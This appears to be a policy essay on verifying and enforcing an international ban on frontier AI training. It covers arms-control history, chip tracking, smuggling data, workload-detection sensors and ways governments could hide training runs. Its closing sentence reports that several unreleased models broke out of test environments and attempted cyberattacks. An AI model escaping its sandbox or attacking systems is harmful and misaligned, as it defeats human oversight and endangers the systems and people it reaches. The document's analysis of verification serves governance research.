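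### Nuclear limits after New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that inspectors made eighteen visits a year before the pandemic, and that Vladimir Putin ended their access in 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the American government thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

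In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a better treaty, and that Russia promised to stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. By August there was no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

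On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). This made it easy to sign, like the UN declaration on cloning. For the first time in decades, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

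China is the main obstacle to the treaty Trump wants. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing has long said that the other two must make deep cuts first. Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen, but Trump said that morning China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons. Chinese negotiators might well ask for a similar concession in return for freezing AI development while the United States is ahead.

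### Why inspections can reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating is only half of the reason arms control is rare. A country that meant to comply could largely remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Countries usually refuse because inspectors who can catch cheating can also learn things that would help the rival win a war.

Iraq shows how arms inspections can threaten the government being inspected. After the Gulf War, inspectors had to check Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that both hid his weapons programmes and protected his life. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam blocked the inspectors to protect himself. American officials wrongly concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

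Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model. One country might arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first country complies if

[λ + *d*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A country that cheats gets the weapon with probability λ in each period, gains *G* if it succeeds, and loses *k* by trying. The left side is the expected punishment. The two countries save *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the other country can offer all of it as a reward for complying. The cheating country loses this reward if the weapon appears, or if the other country detects the attempt first, which happens with probability *d*.

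Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10%, *S* is 5 and *k* is 0.5. The chance of detection must then be at least 44% if the weapon is worth 30, and at least 89% if it is worth 50. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much that the watching country would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Then a deal is possible for the first weapon but not for the second.

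In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is encouraging for an AI ban, but the result assumes that a cheat can't get far before the other side responds. A secret project already close to AGI might get far in that time, and the complying side would have stopped its own training and would need time to restart.

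Large data centres are hard to hide, so a country can see its rival's without permission. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that one H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them need as much as a town. Two rivals could therefore probably limit the construction of very large data centres without inspections, as the naval powers limited battleships. They couldn't limit training this way, because they can't tell from the building what its chips are doing.

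The temptation to cheat is also strong. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a country that has a hundred. An AGI ban is a limit of zero, so it would need very good detection, and therefore inspectors.

AI inspectors might see model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work, often in the same building. A country that learned a secret from a missile inspection still had to build the missile, but an AI inspector might bring home a training method that saved a rival months of work. The danger is greater for China in one respect, because its government keeps more secrets that inspectors could discover, but American companies have more advanced methods to lose.

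On this theory, a ban depends on finding a way to check one fact without revealing others, as the missile sensor did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) think that this is possible in principle but that much of the technology is untested or does not exist yet.

A weakness of the theory is that it is hard to measure how much an inspection would reveal except by asking what officials feared at the time, and those fears can change quickly. Soviet generals insisted for years that inspections were too dangerous, but Gorbachev's government decided that the generals were mainly protecting the army from embarrassment. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A new leader in Washington or Beijing could therefore matter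 as much as better sensors for monitoring an agreement.

### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armies and businesses use it. A deal needs closer inspection if the two uses look alike. If the technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to look at one thing will see many others.

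They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some appear more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships, aircraft: treaties with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: a treaty with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no treaties |

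Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only treaty they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of checking compliance. Anti-satellite weapons show how talks fail in this corner. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but American officials thought inspectors would learn too many secrets.

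Vaynman and Volpe use four signs to judge whether a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart: physical form, method of development, pattern of deployment and speed of conversion. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart on all four. They use the same chips, are trained in the same way and can run in the same data centres. A company can hand a civilian model to an army as quickly as it can copy a file. AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces, and each extra copy of a model costs little. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

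One proposal is for governments to regulate what others do with AI instead of what AI they possess. States could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

Two good arguments weigh against this pessimism. First, Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI is an extrapolation, because their data leave out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI arguably belongs with those. Second, and more importantly, they have in mind a treaty that forbids military AI but allows civilian AI. An AGI ban would forbid both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart.

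Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have made limits on tanks easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including tractors and family cars, but nobody would have agreed to that. MIRI's limits on large training runs are much less drastic, since people could keep using the models they have, but they involve the same tradeoff: a ban that is easier to check also forbids more useful work.

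Inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training from the permitted use of models. Frontier training is much less widespread than AI in general, because only a few companies do it, in a few places. That makes it somewhat more like uranium enrichment, which states have agreed to let inspectors watch. But the companies also serve customers and armed forces from the same data centres. Frontier training probably belongs somewhere between nuclear material and the dead zone, and it would move closer to nuclear material if governments made companies do it in separate buildings.

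The two theories differ on why the superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to freeze them in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos while its space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. For AI, the first explanation suggests spending money on sensors, and the second suggests making permitted work look different from forbidden work.

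### Coalitions against a shared threat

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its proposed agreement does not need every country to join, because a coalition led by the United States and China could deny chips to countries outside it, offer them supervised computing power if they joined, and sabotage their projects if they raced ahead. Such a coalition would have to include rivals, but Scher, who works at MIRI, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union made many arms agreements. Scher also agrees with Tegmark that superintelligence would threaten its owner too.

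The most famous coalition of enemies is the one that defeated Nazi Germany. Xi referred to it at the Shenzhen summit, three days after an aide to Putin did. It is a poor model for an AI ban. The Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler until he invaded in June 1941, and the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it. Once the threat was unmistakable, the allies cooperated quickly and on a huge scale, but the Soviet Union still stole its ally's atomic secrets, and the coalition collapsed soon after the victory. The allies also faced an outside enemy, whereas the most dangerous AI projects belong to the countries that would have to lead a ban.

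Baker and colleagues cite two later shocks, one of which was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within three weeks, the UN Security Council ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism. Russia and China voted in favour, but they had their own reasons to fight terrorist groups and gave up none of their power.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better example, since each superpower was the other's threat. A hotline and the partial test ban followed within a year. But the Soviet Union also responded by building many more missiles, and the first treaty to limit them did not come until 1972. Scares that were less public seem to have had even less effect. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms, when technical failures or human errors made an attack seem imminent, made governments much more willing to pursue arms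 control. An AI accident that only specialists understood might have just as little effect.

Fear was rarely the only motive, either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued the 1972 treaty on missile defences for disarmament, stability and advantage all at once. Scher's example of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also involved more than fear. Manufacturers could sell substitutes. Scher acknowledges that the industry was tiny by comparison, worth about $10 billion when NVIDIA's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. (This compares the size of a market with the value of a company, but the gap is large by any measure.)

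MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how a coalition deals with outsiders. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Israel and the United States, not a coalition of former enemies, carried out most of the sabotage and bombing that have set Iran's programme back. Russia and China did vote for UN sanctions on both countries, until relations with Washington worsened. In 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

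## Checking chips, training runs and research

To check a ban, inspectors could count chips, find out what those chips are used for, and keep track of the people who know how to build AI. Governments could start counting chips soon, but research is much harder to check, because a new training method may need only a few people and a modest computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could probably verify many agreements on AI, even if they had to begin very soon. Most of the methods they describe would need years of development first, so inspectors would have to rely on visiting sites in person until then.

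### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, the main maker of AI chips, also does most of the packaging that joins each processor to its memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, and an inspector at each could record every chip as it left. These inspections would reveal how much the owners produce, which is a commercial secret, but nothing about anyone's AI models.

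Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes companies whose employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. Doing this for millions of chips would be very expensive, so a treaty would also need an electronic register.

China's own chips are a small part of the total. Huawei, its leading designer, produces about 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). But American inspectors would still need access to the plants that make these chips, in an industry that Beijing considers strategic. Secret plants are less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant for frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly in the next few years.

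Chips are harder to follow after they are sold. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten cite public data from Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest buildings.

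### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling gives some idea of how well governments can track chips now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%.

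Estimates of the computing power available to China are just as uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. If China joined a ban and declared its chips, nobody could use estimates this uncertain to show that the declaration was complete.

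Even one company can be hard to audit. Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents computing power to Chinese companies, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) reports that NVIDIA checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the American government's request and found about 86,000. NVIDIA later said that visits to more warehouses had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. A year after the audit, NVIDIA and the American government still hadn't publicly established where the other 50,000 or so chips had been.

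Investigators also look for numbers that don't match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, but Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted chips, some to universities.

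A finished model may also contain evidence. In November 2026 researchers reported finding traces of NVIDIA's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). None of these methods requires the suspect's permission, but they usually work only after the chips have gone, and the last one requires a model that outsiders can examine.

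The smuggling record probably makes tracking look harder than it would be under a treaty. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce an American rule. If China joined a ban, its own officials would have to register the chips. The record is a better guide to what would happen if a treaty member cheated.

### Registers, inspections and location signals

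Scher and Thiergart describe a simple way to count the chips that already exist. Each country declares its AI data centres and keeps a register of who owns which chips and where they are. Inspectors visit, check a random sample against the register, and leave cameras behind to make sure nobody removes chips. Governments could do this with today's technology. The inspectors wouldn't need to see any software, though they would learn how much computing power a country has and where it is, which would interest a military planner.

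Chips could also help verify their own location. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, so the method's security depends on the security of that key.

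CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspection and ping-based verification were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough to use. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But CSET was studying smugglers, and a government could spend far more on defeating the system. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a government, and wrote in 2024 that secure new ones were at least two years away.

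Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to make sellers protect them with a security mechanism. Commerce could choose inspections, location signals or other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions only "periodic" inspections. Inspections that a company can predict are much less useful than random ones.

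The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November the bill was one of three on chip security that Congress might add to its annual defence bill. American officials have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

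A treaty would have to go further than the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips that leave the United States. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and China would be unlikely to accept a count that excluded those chips.

### A hidden cluster

The number of chips a secret project must hide depends on the size of the training run. An H100 delivers roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for about a month. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster draws about 1.4 megawatts.

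| Training run | Chips needed for a month | Power | Share of the world's 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI's Monitored Threshold) | 10 | 14 kilowatts | 0.00005% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's Strict Threshold) | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 0.005% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 0.05% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 0.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's limit) | 1 million | 1.4 gigawatts | 5% |

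These figures are rough. The MIRI draft assumes faster, low-precision arithmetic, which would cut the number of chips by 60%. A project that could wait a year would need about a twelfth as many.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 7,000 to 10,000 chips. Sites of that size need cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

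Small data centres are hard to identify from the outside. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records. One 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use around 0.1 megawatts.

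The cluster for a 10²⁶ run is therefore well above the size satellites can detect, but the cluster for a 10²⁴ run is well below it. To find the smaller cluster, inspectors would have to rely mainly on counting chips. A register would have to be 99.995% complete to rule out 1,000 hidden chips among 20.2 million, and 99.5% complete to rule out 100,000. If 1% of chips failed each year, owners would scrap about 200,000 annually, and inspectors would need to see the remains. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is 660 times what the smaller cluster needs. Those chips have many different owners, but a government could probably gather 1,000 of them.

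A low threshold is safer because it leaves more margin for algorithms to improve. But each time negotiators cut the threshold by a factor of ten, inspectors have to find clusters a tenth of the size, and many more buildings could contain one. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would still work at low thresholds, and that the search for hidden clusters would fail first.

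Inspectors could miss large clusters too. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government concealed it. They used only public research, though, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Inspection would also get easier over time if no new chips escaped the register, because inspectors would only have to find chips hidden before the ban, and these would gradually break down.

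### Telling training from ordinary use

The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models (inference), so inspectors would need evidence that a declared data centre was not using the same chips for training.

Accounting could provide some of it. The operator records every job, including its code, its data and the chips it used, and shows that these jobs explain all the available chip-hours. Inspectors then re-run a random sample and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, and re-running always exposes a false one, the chance that *n* samples catch at least one is

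1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose an operator hides the 1,000-chip run inside a declared data centre of 100,000 chips by falsifying 1% of the records. Checking a random sample of 100 records would expose the run 63% of the time, and checking 300 would expose it 95% of the time.

Re-running the work is harder than the formula implies. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and a cheat might design false records to pass the check. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to handle the first problem but list the second as unsolved. Inspectors would also need the model's weights and data, so they would have to use computers that both governments trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and nobody seems to have built such a facility.

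A limit on network connections requires less trust. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. At the speed assumed above, one group would take 62 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but 226 days for one of 10²⁴. The method therefore suits a high threshold much better than MIRI's lower one.

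| Check | State in late 2026 | What inspectors might learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared jobs | Methods exist, but not the trusted computers | Weights, data and code, if the computers leak | Records designed to pass |
| Network limits | Possible with slightly modified equipment | How the data centre is wired | Small runs inside one group |
| Devices that record network traffic | Designs and early research | Potentially everything the chips exchange | Both sides must vet the device |
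| Sensors for power or current | Laboratory tests on single chips | When chips are busy and with what kind of work | Disguised work |
| Security features inside the chip | Partly built in, unproven against governments | Potentially everything the chip does | Distrust of the manufacturer |

Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But China would have to trust a chip that an American company designed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold to China, and NVIDIA denied there were any.

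A separate device could come from a source that both sides had examined. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone interfered with it. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips. The processor could check that a chip's memory matched the declared work without showing an inspector the contents. Two years later, the monitoring hardware needed for verification is still mostly at the research stage.

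*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. The recording would help inspectors check declared work, but it can't reveal an undeclared cluster.

### Sensor tests in 2026

Electrical sensors made progress in 2026, partly because researchers can test them on a single chip. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. Several laboratory tests followed.

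For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers made 930 five-second recordings of an NVIDIA H200 chip's current draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights. The researchers then disguised the training in four ways, and for three of the disguises an improved detector still caught it at least 99% of the time.

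*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used measurements that chips already report to detect hidden training. According to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, this method was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but its accuracy fell to 43% when the training was disguised in one particular way. An operator might also falsify its own chips' measurements, which is a good reason to use an outside sensor.

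Kimpson's own monitor learns what permitted work looks like from a recording of it and raises an alarm at anything else, so it does not need examples of cheating. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss hidden training without giving inspectors any sign of a problem.

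It is not clear how well this would work in a data centre. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but 100,000 chips at that rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run would cause.

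Training on problems with checkable answers creates another difficulty, because the model uses inference to attempt each problem. Such a run may therefore spend much of its time on work that looks permitted and update the weights only occasionally.

Power meters also measure a chip's work poorly, because some calculations use far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that in the worst case a meter alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. With the most favourable restrictions and the ability to re-run declared work, the amount that could be hidden falls to about 6% of capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that equals the work of about 6,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five days but would need about 16 months for one of 10²⁶.

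None of these checks is good enough alone, but they have different weaknesses. An operator who falsified the records would also have to make the power readings and network traffic match them. With inspectors on site, a ban on 10²⁶-FLOP training runs in declared data centres looks practical fairly soon. A 10²⁴-FLOP limit would need either much better instruments or an order to switch off chips whose use nobody could verify. The MIRI draft allows such an order, which would work but would also shut down useful services.

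### Training spread over many small sites

A training run can be split between distant sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter language model on computers spread over three continents. The run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval but below the level it forbids. Chips that are far apart exchange updates slowly, so developers have devised methods that need fewer exchanges.

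These methods weaken several checks. Satellites can't find a site with a few dozen chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software has more trouble recognising training when the work is divided among several providers. Network limits also become less effective as training needs less traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might together complete a large run, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

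The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A month-long training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 1,000 of these chips, or 63 such sites. Linking the sites would be illegal, but each would look legal by itself. A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 6,250 sites, and an attempt to buy and coordinate that many would probably attract attention.

Spreading a training run across several sites takes at least as many chips, and usually more. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and relying less on searches for suspicious buildings. A register of chips would have to include small purchases, and patterns of ownership might reveal more than any single site. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of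 high-end chips for months.

### Watching researchers

Counting chips reveals little about research on algorithms. Researchers have to test new training methods by running them, and the MIRI draft would let inspectors see the code for any run above 10²² FLOP. But ten chips can complete a run of that size in a month, and researchers can test many ideas with less computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to enforce the limits on research.

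Baker and colleagues count these among their six layers of verification. Such measures need little new technology, so governments could introduce them quickly. A whistleblower can also explain what a project is for, which a power meter can't show. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective the measures would be, since that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

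The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how rarely insiders may talk. If 30,000 people worked in it for fifteen years before the first important defector reached the West, there was one such defection in 450,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would last 1,500 years before anyone exposed it. This estimate is too pessimistic, because most people in the Soviet programme knew only a small part of it, few could leave the country, and nobody had offered them a reward. A treaty could offer money and asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These offers would probably still work better in the United States, where employees of AI companies often talk to reporters, than in China.

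Interviews have a mixed record too. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and abroad if necessary. Most of the scientists they asked refused a private interview on the UN's terms, and none had gone abroad for one before the invasion of March 2003. Iraq correctly denied having banned weapons, but the US government did not believe it. An AI researcher who truthfully denied doing forbidden work might not be believed either. Interviews are more useful when inspectors can compare the answers with records, or with what colleagues say separately.

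Inspectors could also follow the careers of leading researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If dozens of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same city, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.

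Tracking researchers would work best against a secret project that needed famous people. Younger researchers would be harder to follow. A ban would also cause many experts to change jobs and stop publishing, which would make it harder to notice those who had left to join a secret project. Monitoring thousands of people would be very intrusive. Governments could abuse it, and some researchers would refuse to cooperate even if they had nothing to hide.

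As AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of effort, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. This approach also doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

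AI might eventually help the inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart describe an AI inspector, trusted by both governments, that could examine a laboratory's code and records and report only whether the laboratory had broken the rules. This would protect secrets much better than a human inspector could. But the two governments would first have to agree on a system that neither had tampered with, and the system would have to understand AI research well enough to recognise a forbidden idea.

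For now, limits on research would probably stop most of the open work at universities and companies, which need to publish, recruit and raise money. Inspectors would depend mostly on luck and on an insider willing to talk to find a small secret team with government support.

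## Enforcing a ban and keeping it in force

Detecting a violation helps only if other countries can then stop the project, or at least ensure that the violator loses more than it gains. A violator can easily ignore the mildest responses, and other countries would find the harshest ones hardest to use against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build AGI.

| Response | Who could do it | How fast it works | Where it would fail |
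|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any member | Days | A government that lies |
| Inspection at short notice | The United States and China together | About a day after approval | Either of those two, if it objects |
| Loss of chip supplies | The United States and its allies | Years, as old chips wear out | A country that already has enough chips |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Large economies | Months to years | The largest economies, and rulers who let their people suffer |
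| Sabotage | A few countries with skilled hackers and spies | Minutes, after long preparation | Isolated projects with good backups |
| Military force | A few strong armed forces | Hours or days | Countries with nuclear weapons |

### Explanations and inspections

Under the MIRI draft, a country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation isn't good enough, the coalition can order a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country has to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

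This is fast enough to be useful, since 100,000 hidden chips would take about a month to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet veto was a similar defect in the biological weapons treaty. Negotiators could fix this by giving each power a few inspections a year that the other can't veto.

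### Chips and sanctions

The United States and its allies could stop selling chips to a violator almost immediately. But the chips it already had would keep working for several years, so a cutoff would do more to limit its next project than to stop the current one.

The loss would hurt China because it makes few AI chips of its own. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Huawei doesn't expect to match NVIDIA's H200, a 2024 chip, until late 2027.

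China could eventually make up the difference if it had the right machines. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon, aren't ready for production, but that American and allied companies speed up their progress by continuing to provide servicing. Chiu thinks existing American export rules offer a way to respond. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that Washington can't cut off machines on its own and needs its partners to join it.

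No comparable cutoff would work against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply it, but they rely on American military protection. China would therefore be signing a ban whose main peaceful penalty works only against China. It does have leverage through its exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Its restrictions on those exports in 2025 helped bring Washington to a trade truce.

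That truce is discouraging evidence about whether governments will use the penalties they have. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held back from imposing new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. A secret AGI project would be a much more serious offence, but the evidence for it might be less clear.

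Broader sanctions on trade, banks and travel usually work slowly, if they work at all. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted serious limits on it in 2015. A country close to AGI would need to hold out for much less than nine years.

### Threatening China to get a deal

Some people want to use economic pressure earlier, to obtain an agreement. In October 2026, Goldstein and Salib proposed that Washington threaten to throttle China economically unless it agrees that both countries will slow AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had already called for slower development, and several unreleased models had recently broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

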